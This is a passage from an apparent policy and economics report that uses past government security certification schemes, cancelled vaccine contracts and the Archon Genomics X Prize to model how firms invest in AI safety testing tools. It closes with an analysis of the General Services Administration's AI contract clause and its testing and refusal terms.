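Agencies did not consistently ask for security. The National Academies examined 30 federal requests for proposals from 1989, 10 from the Defense Department and 20 from civil agencies. Five contained no security requirements. Thirteen told suppliers to follow the government's security standards, but three of these, all from the Defense Department, did not specify an Orange Book class. Only six asked for the ability to record users' activity, which was part of class C2.

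The sample is small, and agencies still had three years to comply, but it does show that suppliers had reason to doubt the government's commitment when they had to decide whether to invest. The National Academies' committee also concluded that agencies that nominally required rated products tended to buy whatever was available, useful and compatible with their existing computers. Suppliers had seen no detectable loss of sales from the lack of a rating.

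The purchasing process itself could weaken a security requirement. Suppliers sometimes objected that strict security rules limited competition. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement from one purchase of personal computers because no product met it. Agencies with tight budgets could make security an optional extra that did not count when they chose a supplier.

Buying unrated products became harder as more companies had their standard products evaluated. According to Lipner, government customers eventually struggled to find a commercial operating system that had not gone through a C2 evaluation. Agencies may therefore have complied mainly because suppliers had already obtained evaluations. There seems to be no reliable count of how many unrated systems agencies bought after the deadline.

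*NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on an NSA project, reports that national security buyers chose ordinary commercial products for their features and lower cost despite repeated warnings about security. It concludes that the government market was "far too small" to influence successful commercial suppliers.

### From government testers to private laboratories

The Orange Book evaluations were open only to American companies, and other countries responded by setting up their own. A company that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. In the 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries agreed to replace their separate standards with the Common Criteria.

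Under this system, suppliers pay private laboratories to evaluate their products under government supervision. Countries also recognise one another's results, so one evaluation can open several markets. This makes it worthwhile to spend more on certification because the supplier can spread the cost over more sales. In 2014, 17 countries conducted evaluations and another nine accepted them, according to Lipner.

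The Common Criteria also separated a product's security features from the level of assurance that those features work. Suppliers could now seek high assurance for a simple product, which had been difficult under the Orange Book because it combined the two. Ware warned that suppliers could choose their own combinations of features and assurance, leaving customers to build systems from certified products that had little in common. A certificate therefore showed that a product had met particular claims, which might not be the ones that mattered to the customer.

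Even with private laboratories, the new system at first demanded as much design documentation as the old one. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products proved no more resistant to attack than others. By 2005, some national authorities were questioning the process. They eventually concluded that the detailed, document-heavy examinations had brought no benefit, and replaced them with tests of narrowly specified features. In 2014, the American authority decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

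The government's own evaluators had demanded the same sort of documents when suppliers paid them nothing, so the laboratories' dependence on the companies they tested can't be the whole explanation. Assessors of any kind are drawn to documents because checking them is easier than finding out whether a determined attacker could break in. An independent AI assessor could likewise spend most of its time checking whether a developer has written a safety policy.

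### FedRAMP

The US government now uses a similar approach for cloud services, the software and computing capacity that agencies rent over the internet. It created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that each agency would not have to check the same service from scratch. The provider pays to meet a long list of security requirements, and usually pays an accredited private assessor to check that it has met them. Once a service is authorised, other agencies can reuse the evidence.

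The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2024 that agencies and cloud providers gave estimates of certification costs ranging from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. A large cloud company can recover that from a few big customers, but a small firm may have to spend it before it has any government revenue.

Providers have also usually needed an agency to sponsor them. The sponsor spends staff time reviewing the evidence and accepts the risk of using the service, while other agencies get much of the benefit. Each agency therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first. A new provider can get stuck, because agencies want services that are already authorised and the provider can't get authorised without a sponsor.

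In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. It replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks of the provider's systems, and its pilot allowed providers to apply without a sponsor. The first phase of the pilot covered low-risk services. The second, for moderate-risk services, began in late 2025, and FedRAMP planned to open the new route more widely during 2026.

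Removing the sponsor requirement makes entry cheaper and easier for small firms. But a sponsor was also a likely customer, so a firm that found one had some evidence of demand before paying most of the cost of authorisation. Under the new route, a firm could obtain an authorisation and have no customers. The automated checks may also improve security, since a written description can be out of date by the time anyone reads it. It's too early to tell how well the checks work.

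### The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification

The Defense Department's latest scheme covers its contractors' computer networks. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information have had to meet 110 security requirements, but the department mostly took their word that they did. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was supposed to require proof, and a company without the right certificate for a contract would be unable to win it.

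The department released the first version in January 2020. It had five levels and required an outside assessment of every contractor it covered. The department planned to phase in the requirement over about five years. Contractors complained about the cost, especially for small businesses, and in November 2021 the department suspended the scheme while it wrote new rules. It reduced the levels to three and allowed many contractors to assess themselves.

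The new rules took almost four years. A rule published in October 2024 set up the programme, and another published in September 2025 let the department put the requirement into contracts. The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessment. Wider use of outside certification is scheduled to begin on 10 November 2026, and the rollout is due to be complete in November 2028.

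The department estimated that an outside assessment at the middle level would cost a small company a little over $100,000 every three years, including the company's own staff time. The estimate leaves out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors had already been required to meet them for years. If many had not done so, CMMC would lead them to spend much more than the assessment costs.

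#### Assessors who invested early

Despite the delay, contractors that had improved their security in 2020 at least had safer networks, and they still needed to meet the 110 requirements. But firms that had prepared to sell assessments lost the customers they had expected.

Assessment firms had to pay fees to the scheme's accreditation body, train their staff and pass a government check of their own networks. The first firms gained approval in mid-2021, a few months before the suspension, but could not issue certificates under the new programme until the start of 2025. From 2022 some carried out voluntary assessments alongside government staff, and firms could also offer other security services, so they may still have had some income.

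There seem to be no published figures on how much the early assessors invested, how many gave up or how much revenue they lost. The delay presumably hurt specialists most, since a large consultancy could move its staff to other work. A testing firm could face the same problem if it hires people because a government has announced an AI assurance requirement, then waits years for the rule.

### Paying for certificates or for security

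These schemes led companies to spend money when certification was a condition of selling something they already made. C2 is the best example, because suppliers could add the rating to their standard operating systems. Companies also invested for a while in products that existed mainly to earn a higher rating, but abandoned them when customers did not appear.

It is harder to show that security improved. C2 required features such as individual logins and records of users' activity, which are now common, but Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway. He also thinks the Orange Book diverted researchers and suppliers into excessive documentation and features that customers never used, and that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits overall. Ware was more favourable in 1997, and credited the criteria with encouraging better software engineering. However, researchers had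 then only begun to publish the flaws that made the certificates look less useful.

Mandatory controls are the clearest case of money spent on the wrong thing. The people who drafted the Orange Book came mostly from defence, and almost no representatives of civil agencies or commercial users attended the drafting workshops. Banks, for example, worried more about someone altering their records than about someone reading them. The controls did not suit every military use either. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried them in a message-handling system, people could hardly use it. Suppliers had met a specification that did not describe what most users needed.

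The STU-III, a secure telephone from the same period, offers a contrast. The NSA involved manufacturers in its design, and five competed to develop it. Three went on to make products less than three years after the contract award, although the technology had taken many more years of research. The price of a secure telephone fell from over $10,000 to about $2,000, according to the National Academies. In 1990 the Defense Department bought several thousand and lent most of them to its contractors, because a secure call requires a secure telephone at both ends.

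The telephone was easier to build than a secure operating system. Its makers also had a more definite customer, which helped write the specification and then bought the phones in large numbers. An agency that wants a new AI testing tool could similarly work with several firms on the requirements and commit to running the tool on its own systems.

AI evaluations would have to be much faster than operating system evaluations were, because developers change their models often. A certificate for a developer's testing process could stay valid longer than one for a model, but evaluators would again be relying on documents, an approach that did little for computer security.

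The Common Criteria authorities responded to that problem by testing narrowly specified features, which is faster and gives suppliers a clear target. This works for a feature such as a login screen, which either rejects a wrong password or doesn't, but it works less well for AI because the questions in an AI test have to stay secret.

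## What companies do when the expected purchase is withdrawn

In the contest model so far, the government is certain to buy from the winner. In the 1980s, however, federal agencies often told suppliers to seek security ratings for their computers and then bought unrated ones. A firm that expects the government not to buy from the winner will spend less on its tool or stay out of the contest.

### The contest with an uncertain purchase

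As before, the contract is worth V = $40 million in profit to the winner, and entering costs each firm F = $2 million. Let q be the chance that the government still buys once the firms have built their tools. If it doesn't buy, every firm loses what it spent. A firm that spends x on its tool, while its rivals together spend R, expects a profit of

q × V × x/(x + R) − x − F

This is the earlier formula with qV in place of V. With n identical firms, each spends (n − 1)qV/n² on the tool and expects a profit of qV/n² − F. Firms enter as long as that profit is not negative, so n can't exceed √(qV/F), which is √(20q) with these numbers.

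If q is 1/2, three firms enter, because √10 is about 3.2. They compete for an expected prize of $20 million, so each spends 2 × 20/9, or about $4.4 million, on its tool. Together they spend $13.3 million on tools and $6 million on entry costs, for a total of $19.3 million. The table gives other cases, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Chance that the government still buys | Firms that enter | Each firm's spending on the tool | Total private spending, with entry costs | Each firm's expected profit |
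|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7.5 | 38.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 6.7 | 26.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.4 | 19.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Spending on the tools falls faster than q, the chance of a purchase. Halving q cuts spending from $30 million to $13.3 million, because one firm leaves and the others have less to compete for. When q is 0.15, only one firm enters, and it spends only the entry cost because it has no rival. When q is below 0.05, even a firm without rivals would expect a loss, so none enters.

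A small drop in q can also cut total spending sharply if it drives out a firm. At q = 0.20, two firms spend $8 million between them. At 0.19, one leaves and the total falls to $2 million. In practice, firms would disagree about q, so the decline would be smoother.

Other customers can keep firms in the contest. Suppose that only four firms can build such a tool, and that each can earn $2 million from other customers with a basic version, whether or not it wins. That covers the entry cost, so all four stay in however small q becomes. Their total spending still falls, from $38 million when the purchase is certain to $23 million at q = 1/2 and $12.5 million at 0.15. If q is zero, they spend only the $8 million they can earn back from other customers. An official who judged the health of the market by counting firms would then miss that none of them was still working on the government's own requirements.

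### Cancellation, delay and a lower price

The model treats withdrawal as a single event, but its effect depends on when it happens and what form it takes.

If the government cancels before a firm has started work, the firm loses the cost of its bid and doesn't build the tool. If the government cancels later, the firm has to decide whether to finish, and the money it has already spent should not affect that decision. Suppose a tool costs $5 million to build and would bring in $1.5 million from other customers. A firm that has spent $4 million should finish, because spending another $1 million will bring in $1.5 million, but a firm that has spent only $1 million should stop, because finishing would take another $4 million. The later cancellation costs the firm more ($2.5 million more in this example), but the public is more likely to get the tool.

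For a small firm, a delay can be nearly as bad as a cancellation. At a required return of 15% a year, putting off a $3 million profit by two years reduces its value today to $2.3 million. Keeping an idle team for those two years at $1 million a year would use up most of that. The assessment firms that prepared early for the US Defense Department's cybersecurity certificates faced such a delay.

The government may also go ahead with the purchase but pay less than it promised. Suppose an agency offers a firm $10 million for safety tests that will cost $3 million to develop and $5 million to run. After the firm has spent the $3 million, the agency reduces its offer to $6 million. If the firm refuses, it loses $3 million. If it accepts, it has $1 million left after running the tests, which reduces its loss to $2 million. It will therefore accept any price above $5 million, and a firm that foresees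 this won't develop the tests.

Hold-up occurs when an agency lowers the price it will pay after a firm has already invested. It doesn't require bad faith, since the agency's budget may really have shrunk. Tougher requirements at the same price have the same effect, as the makers of secure computers found. A firm is safer if its staff could run the same tests for another customer, because the agency then has to match what that customer would pay.

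### The value of waiting

Uncertainty can stop a firm from investing even when the investment condition is met. Suppose a firm can build a tool for $3 million. Legislators will vote on the agency's budget in a year, and there is an even chance that they will approve the purchase. If they do, the firm is sure to win the contract, which would bring it $8 million in profit before the cost of building the tool.

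If the firm builds the tool now, its expected gain is 0.5 × 8 − 3, or $1 million. If it waits for the vote, it spends the $3 million only if the purchase goes ahead, so its expected gain is 0.5 × (8 − 3), or $2.5 million. That gain comes a year later, but discounted at 15% it is still worth about $2.2 million today, so the firm does better by waiting.

With these figures, building at once is better than waiting only if the chance of approval is above about 82%, although the investment condition requires a chance of just 37.5%. If the chance is between the two, a sensible firm that thinks the project is worthwhile will still do nothing for a year, and the agency may wrongly conclude that nobody is interested.

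A firm has less reason to wait if a rival might use the year to get ahead, and no reason if the uncertainty will never be resolved. It also has less reason to wait if it could recover much of the money it spends. A developer can move its engineers to other projects if the vote goes against the purchase, so it risks less by starting early than a specialist that has to hire people for the job.

### The next offer

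A cancellation also changes what firms believe about the government's later promises. Suppose they think an agency is equally likely to be reliable, and keep 90% of its promises, or unreliable, and keep 30%. They would put q, the chance that it keeps a given promise, at 60%. If the agency then cancels a purchase, they should lower the chance that it is reliable from one in two to one in eight, because unreliable agencies cancel seven times as often as reliable ones. That lowers q to 37.5%.

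In the $40 million contest, this would reduce the number of entrants from three to two and private spending from $22 million to $11.5 million. If the agency kept its next promise, q would recover only to 48%. A second kept promise in a row would bring it back above 60%.

Firms should reason this way only if the government was responsible for the purchase falling through. If the supplier failed to deliver, a better supplier might have been paid, so q need not change. Firms may also decide that the risk is confined to one technology or one administration. It therefore matters why each purchase in the following cases fell through.

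### VaxGen's anthrax vaccine

The US government set up Project BioShield in 2004 to stockpile medicines against biological and other attacks. It closely resembled the pull funding in the model, because the government agreed to buy a fixed quantity at a fixed price and paid only on delivery. In November 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) promised VaxGen, a small biotechnology company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine.

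The Government Accountability Office's *Project Bioshield* (2007) describes how the deal went wrong. VaxGen had to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years, although it had not finished its mid-stage trials. An HHS official put the chance of success at 80% to 90%, while a key VaxGen official put it at 10% to 15%. The company signed anyway, hoping that HHS would be flexible about the deadline. In May 2006 HHS gave it another two years to begin deliveries, but that November the Food and Drug Administration blocked VaxGen's next trial because the data didn't show that the vaccine was stable enough. CIDRAP's *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006) reports that the company missed the 18 December deadline for starting the trial and that HHS cancelled the contract the next day.

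VaxGen said it had spent $175 million on the vaccine, according to Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract*. It presumably spent less than that of its own capital, since two earlier government research contracts had reimbursed its costs. The contract attracted private money, but to a company that expected to fail. A small firm can lose no more than its investors have put in, so a one-in-eight chance at $877.5 million may look reasonable to it even when the project is a poor bet for the buyer.

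The supplier failed, but the government had also changed its requirements. The contract referred to a type of emergency use that the FDA said it didn't recognise. Seven months after the award, the FDA issued draft guidance on the evidence it would need before allowing an unlicensed vaccine in an emergency. The government institute that funded VaxGen's early research had assumed that a BioShield product would be about 30% of the way to a licence, and thought the guidance described one that was 85% to 90% of the way there. HHS also bought 10 million doses of the existing anthrax vaccine as a stopgap, which made the new one less urgent and, in VaxGen's view, raised the standard it had to meet. This was a form of hold-up in which the buyer changed the specification rather than the price. HHS disputed several of GAO's findings.

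After the cancellation, HHS still planned to invite new bids for the same kind of vaccine, and the Congressional Research Service calculated in *Project BioShield* that about $4.1 billion was still available for purchases up to 2013. On the day of the cancellation, the president also signed a law that let HHS pay up to half of a contract at milestones before delivery. Even so, industry experts told GAO that companies now questioned whether the government could define its requirements. These interviews are evidence of lower confidence, but they don't show whether companies invested less.

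### Sanofi's Zika vaccine

Sanofi, a large French drug company, lost its funding for a Zika vaccine even though no one reported that it had missed a milestone. In autumn 2016, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the part of HHS that pays for the development of emergency medicines, awarded it $43.18 million for mid-stage trials and manufacturing. If the results were good, BARDA could add up to $130.45 million for late-stage trials, Fox News reported at the time. Public bodies had also supported the first trials, according to CIDRAP's *Sanofi halts work on Zika vaccine amid federal funding cuts*.

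On 17 August 2017 BARDA told Sanofi that it had reviewed all its Zika projects and would "de-scope" the contract. Sanofi announced the decision in a statement on 1 September, reproduced in BioSpace's *Sanofi Quietly Ends Its Zika Vaccine Project* (2017), and stopped developing the vaccine. The amount of its own money Sanofi had spent doesn't seem to be public, but its quick exit suggests that it didn't expect sales to other customers to cover the cost of finishing.

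The government's reversal was limited. BARDA kept funding three other Zika vaccines, including ones from Takeda and Moderna, according to Fox Business' *Sanofi Stops Work on Two Zika Vaccines*. A firm working on one of those had little reason to lower its estimate of q. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's infectious disease institute, said there was no indication that other companies were affected (quoted from CNN in KFF's *Sanofi Halts Zika Vaccine Research But Other Candidate Vaccines Move Forward*). He said this within days of Sanofi's statement, when it was too early to know.

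BioCentury reported that BARDA also agreed to pay for the work needed to bring the project to a point where someone could restart it if the epidemic returned. This made it possible to pause the project at a fairly low cost. An equivalent for an AI testing tool would be paying the firm to document the tool and store its secret questions safely.

Sanofi's exit is limited evidence about purchase promises, because most of what the company lost was push funding for its own trials. The exit mainly shows that a company may not replace public research money with its own, even when it has plenty.

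### Moderna and the mRNA projects

The cancellations of 2025 were much broader. BARDA had awarded Moderna $176 million in July 2024 and another $590 million in January 2025 for mRNA vaccines against pandemic influenza, including bird flu. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that lead the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. The January award would have supported a late-stage trial, according to Fortune (2025). The agreement also gave the government the right, but not the obligation, to buy the vaccine.

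In May 2025 HHS, under a new administration, ended both the award and the right to purchase. Moderna announced this together with positive interim results from an earlier trial, so HHS can't have been responding to a failed milestone.

HHS went further in August. Its wind-down notice listed 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The department rejected or cancelled proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi and others before making any award, so those companies lost little more than the cost of their bids. It terminated two contracts and cut the mRNA work out of several more, but let some final-stage contracts finish to "preserve prior taxpayer investment". The department said the data showed that the vaccines failed to protect effectively against infections such as Covid and flu. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist, told AJMC (2025) that the decision was "just wrong".

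#### What Moderna did next

Moderna continued developing the bird flu vaccine with money from another funder. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccines, agreed to contribute up to $54.3 million to the late-stage trial. In return, Moderna will reserve 20% of its manufacturing capacity for poorer countries in a pandemic, according to CEPI and Moderna's *CEPI to Fund Pivotal Phase 3 Trial for Moderna’s mRNA Pandemic Influenza* (2025). BioPharma Dive reported that researchers gave the first doses in 2026 and aim to enrol about 4,000 adults.

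CEPI's contribution is less than a tenth of the January award, though the two may not cover the same work. The vaccine was far enough along that a smaller sum was worth accepting, as in the example of the firm that has already spent most of its budget. With the reversal, the US government also gave up its right to buy the vaccine, and poorer countries gained a claim on supply.

The cancelled contract's effect on Moderna's wider research spending is harder to judge. That spending fell from $4.5 billion in 2024 to $3.1 billion in 2025, but the contract explains at most part of the drop. Fierce Biotech's *Moderna R&D spend shrunk 31% in 2025 amid major pipeline reorg* (2026) attributes much of it to the end of large respiratory trials, and Moderna's revenue fell by 42% in the same year.

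In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials. He argued that such trials could not pay for themselves without access to American customers, according to Bloomberg's *Moderna Curbing Investment in Vaccine Trials Due to US Backlash* (2026). He also blamed regulatory delays and a smaller market. In the investment condition, he was describing a fall in O, the profit from other customers, as well as in q. The same administration had cancelled the contract and made private sales less certain, so commercial demand could not make up for the lost purchase, although it does in the model.

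Bancel stressed the word "new", and Moderna still expects to launch up to three more vaccines in 2027 and 2028. It has already invested heavily in these products, so it would launch them even if it had lost all confidence in the government. The better test of its confidence is whether it starts new vaccine projects, and it will take years to find out.

### The Archon Genomics X Prize

The Archon Genomics X Prize shows what happens when the reward matters little to the companies that could win it. In 2006 XPRIZE, which had also run the Ansari X Prize, offered $10 million to the first team to read 100 complete human genomes in ten days for no more than $10,000 each. At least eight teams registered, but none could meet the time limit. In 2011 XPRIZE extended the limit to 30 days, cut the maximum cost to $1,000 per genome and added strict accuracy requirements. *Ion Torrent Named First Entrant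 in Genomics X Prize Competition* (Davies, 2012) reports that teams had to register again. XPRIZE later moved the start from early 2013 to September.

Only two teams entered under the new rules. One was Jonathan Rothberg's company, Ion Torrent. In a Nature article reposted by all4bioinformatics (2013), Rothberg said that "the business has become bigger than the prize," and a researcher said that the commercial advantage of such a machine would be "worth way more" than $10 million. XPRIZE called off the contest in August 2013, two weeks before the teams were due to start.

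Peter Diamandis, the foundation's founder, wrote in HuffPost that sequencing was already becoming cheaper and faster without the prize. He was pleased that the foundation had cancelled before signing its agreements with the teams, because it could return the $10 million to the donors. The teams had therefore never been sure of the money, even seven years after the first announcement. There seems to be no public estimate of what they spent preparing.

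O was so much larger than the prize that the prize probably attracted little additional money, so cancelling it probably did little damage to sequencing research. The head of another sequencing company expected accuracy to improve with or without the prize, according to Fight Aging!'s *Genomics X Prize Cancelled*.

The organisers had also paid for a method of measuring how accurate and complete a genome sequence is, which they needed to judge the entries. Diamandis counted this method among the contest's lasting benefits. In a prize for AI tests, the collection of models with planted faults might also remain useful after the prize ended, provided the agency kept it secret.

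### Policy uncertainty and investment

Individual cases can't show how firms usually respond. *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) provides the best-known statistical evidence. The researchers built an index from the share of articles in ten large American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and government policy together. They compared listed companies in industries that sell a lot to the federal government with companies in industries that sell it little. When the index rose, the more exposed companies cut their investment by more, even after the researchers controlled for changes in government spending.

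In *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, Gulen and Ion (2016) used the same index and also found a larger fall in investment among companies that depended on government spending. The effect was stronger for companies whose investments were harder to reverse, as one would expect if they were waiting for the uncertainty to clear.

Both studies measure investment in things like buildings and machinery, but research may respond differently. Atanassov, Julio and Leng found in *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty* that American companies spent about 5% more on research in years when their state elected a governor. Their explanation is that early research gives a company the option of launching a product later, and an option is worth more when the future is harder to predict. If a purchase is uncertain, a testing firm might build a cheap prototype now but put off the large expense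 of hiring staff and securing its computers.

The newspaper index also covers taxes, regulation and other topics. It shows that companies that depend on government customers are sensitive to political uncertainty in general, but an agency can't use the index to estimate how much private investment it would lose by cancelling one contract.

### A pause or lasting damage

If a cancellation only pauses private spending, that spending recovers once the government makes a similar offer again. If the cancellation does lasting damage, the new offer attracts fewer firms, or less of their own money, than the original did. A drop in spending straight after a cancellation fits either case, because even a firm that fully trusts the government stops work on a tool that nobody is going to buy.

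The clearest evidence would therefore come from a second offer. An agency could compare the number of bidders and their unreimbursed spending with those in the earlier contest, and with contests in a similar field where nothing had been cancelled. Firms that came back but asked for more money up front, or a larger profit for the same work, would be charging for the risk of another reversal. The research on share prices and defence contracts found large gains when listed companies won awards. Smaller gains after a cancellation would suggest that investors had less confidence in the purchases that were supposed to follow.

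None of the four cases provides this comparison. BioShield comes closest, since the government had money left and still wanted the same product. But Congress changed the payment terms on the day of the cancellation, so if more companies had bid in the next round, milestone payments could have been the reason. A slower loss of confidence, like the one Belenzon and Cioaca suspect followed the separation of research and production contracts, would be even harder to detect.

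Firms can also lose the ability to respond. A small testing group that lays off its staff during a two-year gap may not be able to rebuild the team when the money returns, even if it trusts the new offer. Then q could recover fully while C, the cost of developing the tool, stayed higher than before. The group's former employees may have joined the large developers, whose tests would then have fewer independent competitors. An official could find this out sooner by tracking where the staff went than by waiting for the next contest.

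Changes in AI purchasing policy create the same difficulty. When new rules replace old ones after an election, a firm has to guess whether the next administration will replace them again. A smaller contract that will survive an election is worth more to the firm than a larger one that might not.

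## What governments now require of AI suppliers

American rules for buying AI have already changed under a new administration. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies, told agencies to test any AI that could affect people's rights or safety before using it, and to have someone who had not worked on the system review the results. OMB also encouraged agencies to ask suppliers of generative AI for their test results, including those from red-teaming. Its purchasing memorandum, M-24-18, followed in September and applied to solicitations issued from late March 2025. The new administration replaced it on 3 April, so it governed new solicitations for less than two weeks.

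The replacement memos, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it, kept much of the testing, so money a supplier spent preparing for M-24-18 was not necessarily wasted. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before deploying it, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it. AI is high-impact if an agency relies mainly on its output for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency that can't see inside a supplier's model can send the model questions and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and collect the results. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that fails to meet the requirements, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

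These tests show whether a system is good enough for a particular job, such as screening benefit claims. An agency that follows the memoranda has little reason to find out whether the same model could help someone make a nerve agent.

The agency does most of this testing and pays for it, while the supplier pays for its own documentation. An agency that must test could hire a specialist testing firm. But OMB gave agencies no extra money for the work, and an agency employee can act as the independent reviewer.

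### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, has written its own terms for AI suppliers. It published a first draft in March 2026, revised it in June and issued a final version on 28 September. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the final version is a "class deviation" from GSA's purchasing regulations and lasts until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rule. The terms took effect on 19 October for new solicitations, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and contracting officers can also add them to existing contracts.

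#### The ban on refusals

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use a supplier's AI system for any lawful purpose. It barred the system from refusing a request on the basis of the supplier's own "discretionary policies".

The ban in GSA's draft could have weakened some safeguards. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and many also run separate filters that block them. GSA did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights (the numbers it learns in training), so a supplier could apparently have kept refusals that came from training. A separate filter, such as one that blocks questions about nerve agents, is easier to switch off. Unless a law required the filter, the supplier would probably have had to remove it for government users. The draft also let the government assess the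 system's safety, so a supplier could in principle have failed the assessment because it complied with the ban.

Law firms disagree about whether GSA's June draft dropped the ban. Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reported that the draft no longer contained it, while Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) listed it among the requirements that remained. Neither FedScoop's nor MeriTalk's account of the final clause mentions such a ban, which suggests that GSA removed it.

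The clause still overrides a supplier's commercial terms wherever the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Those terms normally include the developer's usage policy. Without a ban on refusals, the policy may conflict with the clause less, but a supplier can't assume that its policy will prevail in a dispute.

#### Other changes between the drafts

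The March draft covered any contract for AI "capabilities" and prohibited AI components that foreign companies had made or controlled. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that the draft would reduce the number of vendors and raise prices. The coalition's members sell commercial products to the government and so had an interest in lighter terms, but the contest model also predicts that higher entry costs will drive out some firms.

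In June, GSA replaced the ban on foreign AI with an instruction to "maximize" the use of American models (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The final clause is narrower still, applying only when a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and handles government data directly. A supplier that uses such a model only for its own back-office work is exempt.

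GSA also relaxed its rules on political bias. The first two drafts required suppliers to follow "unbiased AI principles", under which a model had to be truthful and free of "ideological dogmas". The final clause instead requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* notes that an executive order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow the principles. Suppliers must also still provide related documents and testing methods on request.

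#### The government's right to test

The final clause lets the government run automated assessments of a supplier's model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. GSA had included this right since its March draft, which also let the government test at any time with its own benchmarks and required the supplier to provide the tools and interfaces to run them. For an individual order, an agency and a supplier could negotiate changes to several other parts of the draft, including the terms on data and intellectual property, but not to the testing terms.

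The March text makes it fairly clear that the supplier pays to make its system testable and the government pays for the tests. The draft provided no budget for developing or buying tests, and the government spends nothing if it never uses its right to test. An agency that wanted a good test of a system's dangerous chemistry knowledge would have to find the money elsewhere.

The government can keep its benchmarks secret. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft required it to reveal them only if it cited biased AI as its reason for acting against a supplier. Secrecy protects the test questions, but it also prevents suppliers from checking whether a test measures anything useful before the result affects their contracts.

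The wording adds to that risk. The government can test for "unsolicited ideological content", but Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that she doesn't know exactly what this means. If suppliers don't know either, they may spend money on finding out what officials dislike rather than on improving their safety tests.

#### Existing documents and new tests

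The March draft called for suppliers to provide "existing commercial documentation", including system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities, risks and test results. A large developer could therefore send the government a report it had already written for the public. This keeps the cost of selling to the government low but leads to little additional spending on tests.

Suppliers must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safeguards, makes its output more biased or worsens its performance. A supplier needs some form of regular testing to know that its safeguards have weakened. The March draft also required the notice to describe how the supplier had evaluated the change.

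However, the March draft may have given suppliers a reason not to test. Its seven-day reporting period began when a supplier identified the change, so a supplier that never looked for weaker safeguards would have had nothing to report. A minimum testing schedule would prevent this, but the draft didn't include one.

The draft also asked suppliers to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to a new major version at least 30 days before it replaced the old model, and to a minor version at least 15 days before. That would be enough time to run an existing set of questions, but not to develop a new kind of test.

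Some suppliers have to vouch for models they don't control, such as a contractor that sells an agency a document-search tool built on another company's model. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that the contractor remains responsible and may depend on the developer for information about changes and security incidents. The contractor must also vet subcontractors that handle government data, and can use their attestations or existing audit and certification reports as evidence.

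Such contractors might buy independent evaluations, because they know less about the model than its developer does and would suffer if it failed. However, a signed attestation from the developer costs much less, so contractors have little reason to pay for an evaluation if the government accepts either.

#### What a failed test could cost a supplier

The final clause lets the government suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the earlier drafts allowed a suspension only until the supplier had fixed the problem. If the government ends a contract for cause, the supplier can also owe the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. The March draft made suppliers liable for "reasonable" costs, with no cap.

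These penalties can make it worthwhile for a supplier to test its own model first. Suppose a supplier has a $4 million order with a 15% profit margin, so it expects to earn $600,000. If the government ends the order for cause before the supplier earns any profit, the supplier could owe as much as $1 million. With a 10% chance of this happening, its expected profit is

0.9 × $600,000 − 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $440,000

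If better testing reduced the chance to 2%, the expected profit would rise to $568,000. The supplier could therefore justify spending up to $128,000 on that testing, even though nobody is paying it to test.

Because one set of tests would serve every order for the same model, a developer with 50 such orders could justify spending up to $6.4 million on testing, while a contractor with a single order could not. The clause therefore gives the strongest incentive to companies that already do the most testing.

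These figures also assume that the supplier's tests predict the government's results. A supplier that doesn't know the government's questions may reduce the risk much less by testing, and it will concentrate its tests on whatever it thinks could lead to termination. In the March draft, only a supplier that broke the unbiased AI principles was liable for removal costs, so a supplier whose model was politically neutral but very helpful to poisoners would not have been liable.

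#### Who owns a new testing tool

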